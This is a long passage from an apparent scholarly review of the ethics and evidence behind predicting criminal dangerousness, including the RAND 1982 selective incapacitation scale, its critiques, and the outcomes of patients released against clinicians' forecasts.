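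Greenwood's report even contains a hint that judges notice things a record doesn't show. In an earlier study of convicted offenders whom judges had not locked up, he and Joan Petersilia found that those with serious records reoffended less often than those with minor ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. Greenwood inferred that the judges had picked out the better risks among people with bad records.

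### A fair division of risk

Floud and Young (1981) wrote *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice*, the report of a working party on dangerous offenders set up in England by the Howard League for Penal Reform. They argue that when an offender may cause grave harm again, somebody has to bear a risk. If the state releases him, his possible victims risk injury or death, and if the state holds him, he risks losing years of his life needlessly. Floud and Young reject the question of how many innocent people must lose their liberty to make everyone else safer, and hold that the moral problem is to divide these risks fairly.

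Most people are exempt from this calculation because, on Floud and Young's account, everyone has a right to be presumed harmless, much like the right to be presumed innocent. The state may question a person's harmlessness only after that person has forfeited the presumption of innocence. Floud and Young feared that dropping this condition would lead to "universal preventive confinement". They would allow a longer, protective sentence only if the offender was at fault, threatened grave harm and had caused or risked such harm before, and if no less restrictive measure would do.

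In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice*, an article with the same title as the working party's report, Floud (1982) counts death, serious injury, serious sexual assault, and loss of property that causes severe personal hardship among the grave harms. The working party wanted much lower maximum sentences for everybody, with protective sentences for a small number of offenders. The offender could call his own experts and contest the assessment, the judge would have to give reasons, and every protective sentence would go automatically to the Court of Appeal. An independent tribunal would then review the detention regularly. Allen would not receive a protective sentence, because he has no previous record and Floud and Young would not impose one on first offenders.

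Bottoms and Brownsword (1982), in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, applied the four conditions to quarantine. Someone who carries a deadly infection is not at fault, so the conditions would forbid isolating them, which seems wrong. Floud could avoid this result only by limiting the principle to the sentencing of offenders. But if dividing risk fairly is a matter of justice, it is hard to see why the principle should apply only to sentencing.

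Bottoms and Brownsword preferred a test drawn from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, under which only a competing right, not a general benefit to society, can defeat a person's right. They concluded that Allen's certain loss of freedom if the state detains him outweighs the possible loss of other people's safety if it releases him.

Whether this is convincing depends on whether small risks to many people may be added together. Suppose Allen has a one-in-three chance of badly injuring some stranger in a city of 300,000. Each resident's own risk is then about one in 900,000, so it is hard to name anyone whose right to safety could outweigh Allen's right to liberty. Added together, though, these risks amount to a one-in-three chance that someone is badly injured. The difficulty largely goes away if Allen is threatening one particular person, because that person bears the whole risk and so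 has a strong claim to protection.

Bottoms and Brownsword also objected to the report's view that public fear turns a risk into a danger and gives citizens a claim to protection. If that were right, an irrational panic could justify mass detention.

Other writers have defended weighing the harms against each other. Alexander Brooks, who supported American laws that confine sex offenders after their sentences, thought that wrongly releasing a dangerous man was much worse than wrongly holding a harmless one. David Boerner compared such laws to triage, in which a doctor who cannot prevent all harm tries to keep the total down. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, argues against both that wrongly holding a harmless person is worse. A doctor with enough of a drug to save either one patient or five is choosing between duties of the same kind. But a state that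 locks up a harmless person commits the wrong itself, whereas after a mistaken release someone else commits the violence.

Meyerson points out that criminal courts already work like this. They let some guilty people go to protect the innocent, although some of those they acquit will offend again. She thinks calling a detention protective doesn't justify reversing that priority, since the person detained loses just as much liberty. She allows preventive detention in exceptional cases, if the aim is important enough and the evidence is better than a rough generalisation. Anyone who thinks a preventable death is equally bad whoever causes it will reject her starting point, but will also have trouble explaining why courts should acquit so many guilty people.

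### Danger as a present condition

Miller and Morris attack the concept of a false positive. They use the analogy of unexploded bombs found in London after the Second World War. Hardly any of them went off, but a bomb that didn't explode while engineers were moving it had still been dangerous. In the same way, they argue, calling Allen dangerous describes his present condition, which is that he belongs to a group with a known rate of violence. If he later hurts nobody, the prediction of violence has failed, but the classification was still correct.

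This reading clears up a legal confusion. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court doubted whether a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that a mental patient was likely to be dangerous. Miller and Morris reply that a state can prove, to any standard, that a patient belongs to a group in which one person in three becomes violent, but not that he will be one of those who do. Whether that rate justifies holding him is a political question, which no standard of proof can settle.

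The comparison with bombs is less helpful to Miller and Morris on the moral question. It works only if nearly every member of the group resembles a live bomb rather than an empty casing. They believe that members of a high-risk group have fairly similar tendencies to violence, though they admit that an "eternally docile" person might land in one through bad luck. The reoffending figures can't show whether they are right. If about a third of a group attack somebody, each member may have had a one-in-three chance of doing so, or a third may have been certain to attack and the rest certain not to. Meyerson takes the second view, and says that a probability only measures how little we know about the people in the group. Even if Allen does resemble a live bomb, confining him takes years of his life, whereas moving a bomb doesn't harm it.

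Under Miller and Morris's principles, which the National Academy of Sciences adopted as its official position, a court may use forecasts only within the limits of what an offender deserves, as in Morris's limiting retributivism. To punish one offender more because of his risk, the court also needs reliable evidence that he is substantially more likely to be violent than another offender with a closely similar crime and record. For two offenders like Allen and Baker, Miller and Morris would let a court give the riskier man a longer term, or send only him to prison, even if that meant holding three such men to prevent one violent crime.

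They also imagine a sixteen-year-old street gang member who has left school, has no job and has a one-in-twenty chance of taking part in a violent crime within six months. The state may not detain him for that risk. But if he is caught shoplifting, a court may take the risk into account when it sentences him, even if the theft makes him no more likely to be violent. The shoplifting gives the court some authority over him, and the punishment he deserves for it limits how much he can lose. He is still just as likely to be harmless, though, so the principles reduce the harm of a false positive without answering the complaint.

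### Rules judged by their average results

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known defence of statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that statistical rules would never predict worse than experts if both had the same information and had to choose among a few possible outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains why this is true almost by definition.

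Suppose a forecaster has the same information about each of a large number of parolees, and a share *q* of them will reoffend. Because the forecaster can't tell them apart, each gets the same predicted probability, *p*. One common way to mark a forecast, the Brier score, gives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between *p* and what happened, counting a new offence as 1 and no offence as 0. The average penalty is

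*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best forecast sets *p* equal to *q*, which makes the first term zero. If 30% of the group will reoffend, forecasting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21. Forecasting 50% gives 0.25, and predicting that nobody will reoffend gives 0.30. Recht shows that the best prediction also depends only on the group's rate under other ways of scoring forecasts. Nobody knows that rate in advance, but past rates are a good guide as long as the future resembles the past.

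An expert might object that some cases are exceptions to a statistical rule. In Meehl's example, a table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl agreed that a clinician could notice an exception that the table doesn't account for, but replied that we can count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have found one, and ignore these claims if they do worse than the table. Published comparisons mostly support him. In one review of 136 predictions, experts did substantially better than a mechanical rule in fewer than 6% of them.

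Meehl's argument is a strong reason to prefer a good table to a hunch, but it does not show what anyone should do with the prediction. A 30% forecast may be the best available estimate for Allen whether the court responds with six more years in prison or with job training. To choose a sentence, the court also has to decide how bad it is to wrongly hold a man compared with wrongly releasing him. If it is twice as bad, even a rule judged only by its average results would release everyone whose risk was below two in three.

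Recht himself sets limits on the argument. It applies only when a question has a few possible answers and the data are machine-readable, and rules become less accurate as the population changes. He also objects to judging a system by its average performance alone. People care more about what a decision does to them than about how the system performs overall, and judges and doctors may consider things the score leaves out.

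### The claim to be treated as an individual

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to saying that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. Each delinquent, he wrote, is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his life. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors. If every patient were unique, he said, no doctor could learn how to treat one patient by seeing others.

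A group rate sometimes seems a poor reason to act against somebody, however high it is, though Hill was surely right about medicine. The law professor Charles Nesson invented an example, which Meyerson discusses at length. From a distance, a witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner walks away and hides in a shed, and the other 24 kill the guard. The police can't find out who hid. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but hardly anyone thinks a court should convict him on that figure alone.

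Philosophers have explained this reaction in several ways. Jonathan Cohen argued that a high probability may rest on very little information, so that one new fact could overturn it. If former boy scouts are much less violent than other people, for example, learning that this prisoner is a former scout would lower the probability of his guilt. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that evidence against a person should have a causal link to what he did. A witness who recognised the prisoner provides such a link, because the prisoner's taking part would explain what the witness saw. His presence in the yard neither explains the killing nor results from it. The legal scholar Alex Stein objected that the prisoner could test a witness's account by cross-examination but has no way to test the figure of 96.

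Risk scores have some of these weaknesses. Allen can dispute whether he left school early, but if he did, he can't dispute the inference drawn from it. His score might also change a great deal if one more fact about him were included. Thomson's test gives a less clear result, because unemployment or addiction may help cause a robbery, while standing in a yard does not. But scale designers choose items because they correlate with reoffending, whether or not they cause it.

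Barbara Underwood, whom Meyerson cites, raised a different concern, that predicting people's choices insults their autonomy. If the state confines Allen because he will probably choose to rob, it treats the choice as already made and takes away his chance to decide otherwise. This is especially hard on people who would have chosen not to rob. Predicting something that people can't control, such as whether a carrier will spread a disease, does little to insult their autonomy.

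Critics reply that individual treatment of this kind is impossible. Alan Dershowitz and Christopher Slobogin point out that criminal trials also rely on probabilities and convict some innocent people. Frederick Schauer compares two customs officers, one with a written profile of drug couriers and one who relies on experience. The second officer also applies a profile, an unwritten one based on couriers he has seen before, even though he seems to look at each traveller as an individual. Clinicians do the same when they compare a new patient with past patients. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating people as individuals can therefore only mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On that view, a court that used Allen's score would wrong him only if it ignored other relevant facts, such as a job he had just found.

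Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, accepts that statistics can have a place, but he thinks treating someone as an individual takes more than using information well. It requires giving proper weight to the choices by which that person has shaped his or her own life, and not talking as if the person were unable to choose differently. This fits the way most people react to Allen and Baker. Allen chose to threaten the clerk, so a court that weighs those threats is responding to his choices, which it isn't doing if it weighs the fact that a parent left him when he was ten.

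### Judging from a person's own past acts

If choices matter in this way, a forecast based only on what a person has already done might escape the objection. Miller and Morris call this an *anamnestic* prediction and contrast it with an *actuarial* prediction, which relies on how similar people behaved. They imagine a man who has put on an old raincoat and exposed himself to girls in a park every Friday for a year. It is a fine Friday, and he is walking to the park in his raincoat. Anyone can predict what he will do next with much more than one-in-three confidence.

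This is still a generalisation, but mostly one about the man himself. The group it draws on is his fifty or so earlier Fridays, and other people come in only through the background assumption that such habits tend to last. He also chose what he did on each of those Fridays, so relying on them takes his choices seriously. What a person has said he will do can be equally strong evidence. Monahan told a conference of judges that research had never put the probability of violence above one in three. A judge challenged this with the case of a murderer with many earlier violent offences who had promised in court to kill the prosecutor, the judge, the witnesses and every member of the jury.

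Most offenders have no such pattern. Allen has committed one robbery, which doesn't show how often he will rob. To predict that, a court has to look at what other people did after a first robbery, so the forecast again relies on group data. The same is true of killings, since few killers have killed before. A forecast from a person's own acts therefore largely avoids the objection when there is a long run of similar acts and the next one is expected soon, but not when a court uses a short record to predict a rare crime years ahead, as protective sentences usually require.

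Many real scales mix both kinds of evidence. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-item scale for violent offenders, counts earlier property crimes and failure on a previous conditional release, which depend at least partly on what the person did. It also counts schizophrenia and separation from a parent before age sixteen, which nobody chooses. If the designers dropped the unchosen items, the scale might wrongly flag more people. Greenwood noted that a scale with more items predicts better and produces fewer false positives. A court that ignores Allen's childhood out of respect for him as an individual may therefore confine more people who would have done no harm.

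## Evidence from prisoners' own reports: the RAND study of 1982

Most crimes never lead to an arrest, so official records can't show how many robberies a robber commits. RAND's researchers asked prisoners instead, hoping to measure lambda (λ), the number of crimes an active offender commits per year while free. Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse used the answers to build the scale and the crime projection behind Greenwood's proposal, and published both in *Selective Incapacitation* (1982).

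### The survey

In the late 1970s, about 2,200 men in prisons and county jails in California, Michigan and Texas completed a questionnaire for RAND researchers. Most did so in groups of 20 to 30, took around 50 minutes and received $5. Each man first marked on a calendar which months he had been free in the one to two years before the arrest that led to his current sentence. He then answered questions about ten kinds of crime. If he had robbed businesses, for example, he said whether he had done so up to ten times or more. If more, he also said in how many months he had done it, and how often in a typical day, week or month. The researchers divided the number of crimes by the time free to get a yearly rate, so six burglaries in nine months of freedom counted as eight a year.

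Half of the men who admitted any robbery had committed fewer than 5 a year, while a tenth had committed more than 87. For burglary, the figures were 6 and 230. Greenwood and Abrahamse calculated that imprisoning one robber from the top tenth for a year would prevent more robberies than imprisoning 18 robbers from the bottom half for a year each.

Selective incapacitation depends on this unevenness. If every robber committed ten robberies a year, the choice of which robbers to imprison would not affect the robbery rate.

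### Seven yes-or-no questions

Greenwood and Abrahamse then looked for traits that went with high rates among 781 men convicted of robbery or burglary. They left out some traits, such as race and income, that they thought no court should consider. They settled on seven items, each worth one point:

1. an earlier conviction for the same kind of crime
2. being locked up for more than half of the two years before the current arrest
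3. a conviction before the age of 16
4. time in a state or federal juvenile institution
5. use of heroin or barbiturates in the two years before the arrest
6. use of those drugs as a juvenile
7. having a job for less than half of the two years before the arrest, not counting time locked up

A man with 0 or 1 points counted as low-rate, one with 2 or 3 as medium-rate, and one with 4 or more as high-rate. Unless he had used hard drugs, Allen, who has no job and no record, would score 1 and be in the low-rate group with Baker. Leaving school early is not on the list.

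The table gives the average number of robberies a year that convicted robbers reported.

| Score | California | Michigan | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (low) | 2.2 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 2–3 (medium) | 11.0 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| 4–7 (high) | 30.9 | 20.6 | 7.7 |

A few men who report hundreds of crimes can greatly raise an average like this. Greenwood and Abrahamse limited the effect by capping very high rates at the group's 90th percentile. Even so, the typical high scorer reported far fewer crimes than the average for high scorers. Half of the high-scoring robbers in California reported fewer than 12.6 robberies a year. Among Michigan's burglars, low scorers averaged 71.6 burglaries and medium scorers only 34, because two men with no earlier record reported very large numbers.

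### From one man's crimes to a state's crime rate

To estimate how much crime a sentencing policy would prevent, Greenwood and Abrahamse adapted a formula that Reuel Shinnar and a colleague had published in 1975. Let *q* be the chance that a crime leads to arrest and conviction, *J* the chance that a convicted offender is locked up, and *S* the average number of years he then serves. Each crime costs the offender *qJS* years of freedom on average. If he commits λ crimes in a year of freedom, that year costs him λ*qJS* years inside. He is therefore free for one year out of every 1 + λ*qJS*, and the share of his criminal career that he spends free is

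1 / (1 + λ*qJS*).

Since he can rob people outside prison only while he is free, this is also the crime he commits as a share of what he would commit if never locked up.

In RAND's example, offenders commit 10 crimes a year while free, the chance of arrest and conviction for each crime is .03, half of those convicted are locked up, and they serve two years. The expected prison time per crime is .03 × .5 × 2 = .03 years, or about 11 days. Ten crimes therefore add up to 0.3 years in prison for each year free. Offenders are free for 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the time, so prison reduces crime by 23%.

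Under the same policy, a man who commits 5 crimes a year is free for 87% of his career, compared with 38% for a man who commits 55. The second man gives the police more chances to catch him, so he spends more of his career in prison even when the sentences are equal.

Greenwood and Abrahamse imagined a place with 90 low-rate offenders and 10 high-rate ones. If every prison term is two years, 18 offenders are in prison at any time and the rest commit 599 crimes a year. If the authorities knew who the 10 high-rate offenders were, they could keep all of them in prison along with eight others, and crime would fall to 410. If the authorities knew only who used drugs, they would identify 8 of the 10 high-rate offenders but also 22 of the 90 low-rate ones. They could double the drug users' terms to four years and cut everyone else's to about 15 months, which would keep the number of prisoners at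 18. Crime would then fall to 553, about a quarter of the drop possible with perfect knowledge, and 22 of the 30 people subject to longer terms would be low-rate offenders.

The formula also depends on three strong assumptions: that offenders keep offending at a steady rate for much longer than their sentences last, that prison does not change how much they offend afterwards, and that nobody outside commits crimes in a prisoner's place.

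### Fifteen per cent or twenty

For California, Greenwood and Abrahamse put the chance of arrest and conviction for a robbery at .03 and the chance of custody after conviction at .86. They then compared six sentencing policies. The most selective one gave low- and medium-rate robbers a year in a local jail and sent only high-rate robbers to prison, for longer than before. They reported that this policy could reduce robberies by 15% with 5% fewer robbers in prison. Longer terms for all robbers would have required 25% more prisoners for the same reduction.

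Later writers often give the figure as 20%, including Visher (1986) in *The Rand Inmate Survey*, a reanalysis of the prisoners' original answers. The summary of RAND's report gives 15%, but a later chapter estimates that the same policy, with still longer terms for high scorers, could cut robberies by 20% without adding any prisoners.

Texas had much less to gain. A 10% cut in robbery there would have required 30% more imprisoned robbers, mainly because high scorers in Texas reported only a quarter as many robberies as those in California, so each extra year in prison prevented far fewer. Texas also already held its high-scoring robbers for an average of 114 months, about twice as long as the other two groups, whereas all three groups in California served nearly equal terms of about four years. The Texas estimate is rough, because Greenwood and Abrahamse had no Texas figures for the chances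 of arrest and custody and used California's.

Visher suggests that Texas robbers may not have been milder than California's. Texas sent many more convicted offenders to prison, so its prisons held more minor offenders, while California reserved prison for serious repeat offenders. She cites work by William Spelman to suggest that robbers still on the street may have been much more alike in the two states than the prisoners were.

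Most of the projected gain also depended on drug use and employment, the items people were most likely to object to. Greenwood and Abrahamse tried a shorter scale that used only the four items about adult and juvenile records. With the prison population at 95% of its existing size, this scale would have cut California's robberies by 2% instead of 15%. They thought a more carefully built short scale might do better.

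### The men the scale misjudged

Greenwood and Abrahamse reported that their scale put 51% of the men in the right group, and that only 4% were low-rate men whom it had labelled high-rate. They compared this with the sentences the men were serving. If a long sentence is treated as a judge's prediction that a man was high-rate, judges put 42% of the men in the right group and made the worst kind of mistake, labelling a low-rate man high-rate, with 7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who also had to consider how serious each crime was.

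The 51% figure was also too high. Greenwood and Abrahamse first defined low-rate men as the less active half of those convicted of the same crime in the same state, and high-rate men as the most active quarter. But when they measured the scale's accuracy, they moved these boundaries so that the number of men who counted as high-rate roughly matched the number the scale had flagged. Jacqueline Cohen, who reviewed the research in 1983, restored the original definitions and found that the scale was right about 45% of the time. Visher's own count, from the original answers of 886 men, gave almost the same figure.

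| Score | Low-rate | Medium-rate | High-rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 193 | 41 | 22 | 256 |
| 2–3 | 193 | 109 | 88 | 390 |
| 4–7 | 65 | 67 | 108 | 240 |
| Total | 451 | 217 | 218 | 886 |

The scale flagged 240 men as high-rate, but 132 of them (55%) were not. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson had put this share at 56%, using RAND's published tables. The scale also missed half of the men who were high-rate and wrongly flagged 20% of those who were not.

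Unlike the harmless people in the earlier examples, these false positives had all been convicted of robbery or burglary, and about half were medium-rate offenders. But the rest were in the less active half of the sample, and keeping them in prison for eight years would prevent few crimes per year served.

The scale was more accurate for men with low scores. About three-quarters of the men with 0 or 1 point were low-rate, and 93% of them reported fewer than six robberies or burglaries a year. But half of the whole sample was low-rate by definition, which makes this result less impressive. Still, Visher thought such scales might help courts decide whom not to send to prison.

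The scale's accuracy also varied by state. Visher used a measure called relative improvement over chance, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for the best result possible given how many people the scale flags. The scale scored 57% in California, 38% in Texas and 21% in Michigan at identifying high-rate robbers. At least a quarter of the Michigan robbers it flagged reported no robberies. Drug use was the only trait associated with higher rates in every state once Visher controlled for the other items.

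### A forecast of the past

Von Hirsch and Gottfredson argue that the study was not a prediction. To test a forecast, a researcher records people's traits and later finds out what they do. Greenwood and Abrahamse got nearly all the traits and all the crimes from the same questionnaire, and much of it covered the same two years. If a man said that he had been using heroin and robbing shops, his answers linked drugs with robbery in the past, but they couldn't show whether he would still be robbing shops at thirty-five, after five years in prison.

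The scale gave a point to men who had been locked up for more than half of the period, and this item was linked to high crime rates partly because of how the researchers calculated those rates. They divided each man's crimes by his time free, so the same number of crimes produced a higher yearly rate for a man who had been free for less time. Eight burglaries in two years make four a year, but eight in six months make sixteen. Visher found that only 4% of robbers who had been free for six months or less had a rate below two robberies a year, compared with 49% of those who had been free for more than eighteen months. Some of the men who had just come out of custody may really have been more active. Others probably committed several robberies in a short burst, and the calculation extended that pace over a whole year.

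The item on earlier convictions had a different fault. It relied on official files, which the researchers had collected only for men in prison, and they gave every man in a local jail a zero, whatever his record. Since judges tend to send more serious offenders to prison, the item partly measured where a man was serving his sentence, which a court could not know before sentencing him.

Greenwood and Abrahamse also measured the scale's accuracy on the same men they had used to choose the items. A scale nearly always does worse on new people, because some of the patterns in the first group are due to chance. Greenwood and Abrahamse expected only a small loss of accuracy, because they had weighted every item equally instead of fitting the weights closely to the data, and because earlier studies had linked similar items to reoffending. In 1999 the criminologist Kathleen Auerhahn repeated their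 work with a representative sample of California's state prisoners and concluded that the scale's construction had serious theoretical and methodological problems.

### Whether the prisoners told the truth

Because prisoners might lie, RAND's researchers checked their answers in two ways. The questionnaire was not anonymous, so the researchers could compare the answers with official files, and the men generally reported at least as many arrests and convictions as the files showed. The researchers also asked some questions twice in different forms, and 83% of the men passed this test for consistent and complete answers. Only 56% did as well in the comparison with the files, though some of the mismatches came from gaps in the files. Leaving out the less reliable men made no meaningful difference to the main results.

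But these checks could cover only what the police and courts already knew. The most active men reported many times more crimes than their files contained, and nobody could confirm the rest. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson thought some prisoners might have exaggerated to seem tough. About 5% of the active robbers and burglars gave answers that implied they each committed more than 300 crimes a year.

Other prisoners clearly left out crimes. About 28% of the convicted robbers said they had committed no robberies in the period that ended with their arrest. Some may have confused robbery with burglary, since a third of these men did admit to burglaries. Others may have pleaded guilty to a robbery they hadn't committed, or thought the question excluded the crime they were imprisoned for. Visher considers it most plausible that many lied. The researchers recorded these men's robbery rate as zero, so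 robbers who denied any robberies helped define the profile of a low-rate robber.

Many answers were also incomplete or contradictory. RAND calculated a lowest and a highest possible rate for each man, and Greenwood used the highest when he built the scale. Visher replaced both with a single cautious estimate. The averages for California robbers rated low, medium and high on the scale fell from 2.2, 11.0 and 30.9 robberies a year to 0.9, 8.1 and 20.8. The overall pattern remained, even when she kept only the robbers whose answers were clear. Half of that group committed fewer than three robberies a year, and the top tenth committed more than 43.

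The survey is good evidence that a small share of imprisoned robbers commit a large share of the robberies that the whole group admits to. It is much weaker evidence of any one man's robbery rate, because that figure could change severalfold depending on how a researcher interpreted his answers. It would be weaker still as a basis for sentencing, because the men surveyed had no reason to think that admitting to drug use or unemployment could add years to their sentences. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson point out that once prisoners knew of this risk, their answers might change dramatically, and researchers could no longer repeat the survey to check or update the scale.

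Jan and Marcia Chaiken, who worked on the same survey at RAND, examined whether a court could get the same facts from official records. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson report that the Chaikens found five of the seven items either missing from the records or no longer predictive when the records replaced the prisoners' answers. Juvenile files were often incomplete, and few files described drug use in any detail. The most active offenders also tended to be young, so many had not had time to build a long record.

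### The robbers nobody asked

The projection needed to cover all of California's robbers, but the survey reached only those in custody. Fewer than 3% of robberies led to someone being locked up, by Greenwood and Abrahamse's own figures. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson compare their method to studying a city's drug users by interviewing only patients in treatment centres.

The formula filled this gap by working backwards from the number of prisoners. If high-rate robbers are free for a third of their careers, then two-thirds of them should be in prison at any time. California was holding about 6,000 high-scoring robbers, so there should be about 9,000 in total, including 3,000 on the street who each commit some 31 robberies a year. But many people outside prison may have the same traits and rob rarely, or have stopped, which could be why they are not in prison. Occasional robbers with little or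 no record might also commit a larger share of robberies than the formula estimates. In either case, longer terms for high scorers would prevent less crime than RAND projected.

Greenwood and Abrahamse answered that nobody had shown that a significant group of offenders escapes arrest and prison. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson replied that their objection held even without such a group, as long as people outside prison offended at different rates from people inside. When they calculated more cautiously for an imaginary state, counting only the future robberies of men already in custody, the benefit of selective sentencing fell by half.

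Greenwood and Abrahamse had also checked their total. Their formula implied that adults in California committed about 206,000 robberies a year, fairly close to the 250,000 they estimated from police reports. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson objected that a correct total would not show who had committed the robberies, and a later correction supports their objection. Cohen found that the number of low-rate robbers should have been 49,714 instead of 20,471, and Abrahamse agreed. With the corrected number, the low-rate group commits more than 90,000 robberies a year instead of 38,000, and the total rises to about 260,000. That is closer to the estimate from police reports, but the share of robberies by high-rate men drops from about 45% to about 35%, which weakens the case for targeting high scorers.

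### The projection recalculated

Cohen and Visher each reran the formula with RAND's published figures and the corrected number of low-rate robbers. Both calculated that if most robbers served one-year jail terms and high scorers served about eight years, robberies would fall by 13% and the number of imprisoned robbers by 8%. When Visher used her own lower estimates of how often the men robbed, the calculated drop in robberies was again about 13%, but the number of prisoners hardly changed.

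She then tried to reach a 20% reduction by having high scorers serve a little over twelve years, but got only 18%. Because prisoners at the time usually served between half and two-thirds of their sentence, judges would have had to impose terms of roughly 16 to 24 years on high scorers, while other robbers went to jail for one year.

The formula assumes that a robber would have gone on robbing for the whole time he is locked up, which is less likely when terms are that long. Visher cites an estimate that robbers would continue committing crimes for at most about seven more years on average. If a man would have given up robbery after four years, the second half of an eight-year term prevents no robberies. Cohen and Spelman both allowed for this in 1984, and their estimates of the reduction in California fell to between 5% and 10%.

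The estimated effect on crime could change from a decrease to an increase, depending on how many robbers fell into each risk group. RAND's cut-off labelled 43% of California's imprisoned robbers high-rate, although the aim had been to find the most active quarter. When Visher raised the cut-off so that the scale flagged 22%, the same policy would have increased robberies by about 6% and cut the number of prisoners by about 20%. In Michigan, with the original cut-off, robberies would have risen by 33% and the number of prisoners would have fallen by nearly half. Michigan's imprisoned robbers were already serving five years on average, and the scale flagged few of them, so the policy would mainly have released medium-rate robbers much earlier.

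None of these calculations allows for robbers who work together. By RAND's own figures, the average California robbery involved 2.3 offenders. If one goes to prison, the others can carry on without him or replace him. Greenwood and Abrahamse suggested that deterring other people might offset any such effect, but von Hirsch and Gottfredson found no evidence that the two cancel out.

### What the men did after release

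RAND itself ran the first real test of the scale as a forecast. In *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, Greenwood and Turner (1987) followed about 200 of the California men from the original survey, all of whom had been convicted of robbery or burglary and had been out of prison for at least two years. They compared the number of times each man was arrested after release with his score from the survey.

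About three-quarters of the men were arrested within two years. The men the scale had labelled high-rate averaged 1.1 arrests a year, and the others averaged 0.8. But in the survey, the high-scoring robbers had reported about four times as many robberies as the rest. Greenwood and Turner found that the scale's relative improvement over chance was 39% when they judged it by what California's prisoners had said about their past, and 24% when they judged it by arrests after release.

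They also tried a five-item version on about 2,700 young men released from two of California's youth institutions. High scorers averaged 2.7 arrests a year, compared with 1.2 for the others. This difference was clearer, but the improvement over chance was still only 20%.

The gap existed before the men went to prison, so changes in prison can't be the whole explanation. During the period the survey covered, high scorers reported several times as many crimes as the others but had only 1.3 times as many arrests. If the men's reports were true, the police had made an arrest for only one or two of every hundred crimes by high scorers, and for three or four of every hundred by everyone else. The original projection had assumed the same risk of arrest per crime for all of them.

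High-rate offenders might be better at avoiding arrest, or they might have exaggerated how many crimes they committed. Greenwood and Turner looked for signs of skill in the arrest reports of 11 of the men and found very little. Many had not taken even simple steps to avoid being identified. This slightly favors exaggeration, but arrest reports cover only crimes for which someone was caught, and 11 men are too few to settle the question.

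Greenwood and Turner concluded that their results neither confirmed nor refuted the 1982 study, because arrests are a poor measure of how many crimes someone commits. That conclusion is fair, but it does not help the case for using the scale in court. If arrests are the better measure, the men the scale would keep in prison longest commit crimes only slightly more often than the rest. If prisoners' reports are the better measure, officials could not use their own arrest records to check whether the scale works. Greenwood and Turner suggested that future surveys ask prisoners for the approximate time and place of each crime, so that researchers could look for a matching police report.

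## Evidence from people released against the forecast

Greenwood and Turner could test RAND's scale because the men they followed had left prison. If officials keep someone locked up because of a forecast, no one can detect a false positive.

Wrongly releasing a dangerous patient is easier to notice than wrongly detaining a harmless one. Steadman, in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, describes how a judge in Albany County, New York, reluctantly released a man called John Richards in 1973. Richards had gone to hospital in 1970 as unfit to stand trial for stabbing two strangers, and by 1973 nobody could find the victims or any witnesses. Within a month of his release, the police arrested him for stabbing another man to death. A local newspaper wrote that people who couldn't recognise dangerous patients should not hold jobs that required it. No newspaper could have reported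 that the state had mistakenly kept a harmless patient for ten years, because nobody could have identified that patient. Monahan, in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, lists this imbalance among the reasons psychiatrists predict far more violence than occurs.

Computer scientists call the missing information the selective labels problem. A label is a recorded outcome, such as whether a defendant committed a new crime, and the records contain labels only for people who were released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. Judges release 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 (20%) commit a crime. If none of the other 40 would have offended, the true rate for the whole group is 12%, but if all of them would have, it is 52%. The 20% rate may not apply to the other 40, because the judges may have held the defendants who made threats in court, which the score does not record. Software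 trained on the 60 has the same gap in its data, and adding more released defendants won't fill it.

The obvious way to test a forecast of violence is to release some of the people predicted to be violent. Monahan's *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) argues that if every patient the police bring to hospital as dangerous is committed, nobody will know how many would have been violent. American courts sometimes created this experiment unintentionally, though no state was likely to run it on purpose. The table shows what happened to five groups of patients and defendants who were released although clinicians had judged them dangerous.

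| Group | Who judged them dangerous | Number | Years followed | Share who did it | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York patients moved after *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) | State psychiatrists | 967 | 4½ | 20% | Any assault, in hospital or outside |
| Pennsylvania patients released after *Dixon v. Pennsylvania* (1971) | State psychiatrists | 438 | 4 | 14% | Injuring another person |
| Massachusetts offenders released against advice | Harry Kozol's clinical team | 49 | 5 | 35% | A serious assault |
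| Patuxent patients in Maryland released against advice | The institution's psychiatrists | 221 | 3 | 46% | Any new offence, violent or not |
| New York defendants once unfit for trial | Two court-appointed psychiatrists | 96 | 3 | 14% | Arrest for a violent crime |

### The Baxstrom and Dixon patients

Johnnie Baxstrom had finished his prison sentence, but New York kept him in a hospital for the criminally insane. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, because it had never given him a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The state was holding nearly a thousand other people in the same way, and it had to move them to ordinary mental hospitals.

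These patients were reputed to be among the most dangerous in the state, and they had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. The ordinary hospitals prepared by setting up secure wards and teaching staff judo. Henry Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza then followed the patients for four and a half years. Four out of five assaulted nobody, even counting attacks that caused no injury. Only 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital.

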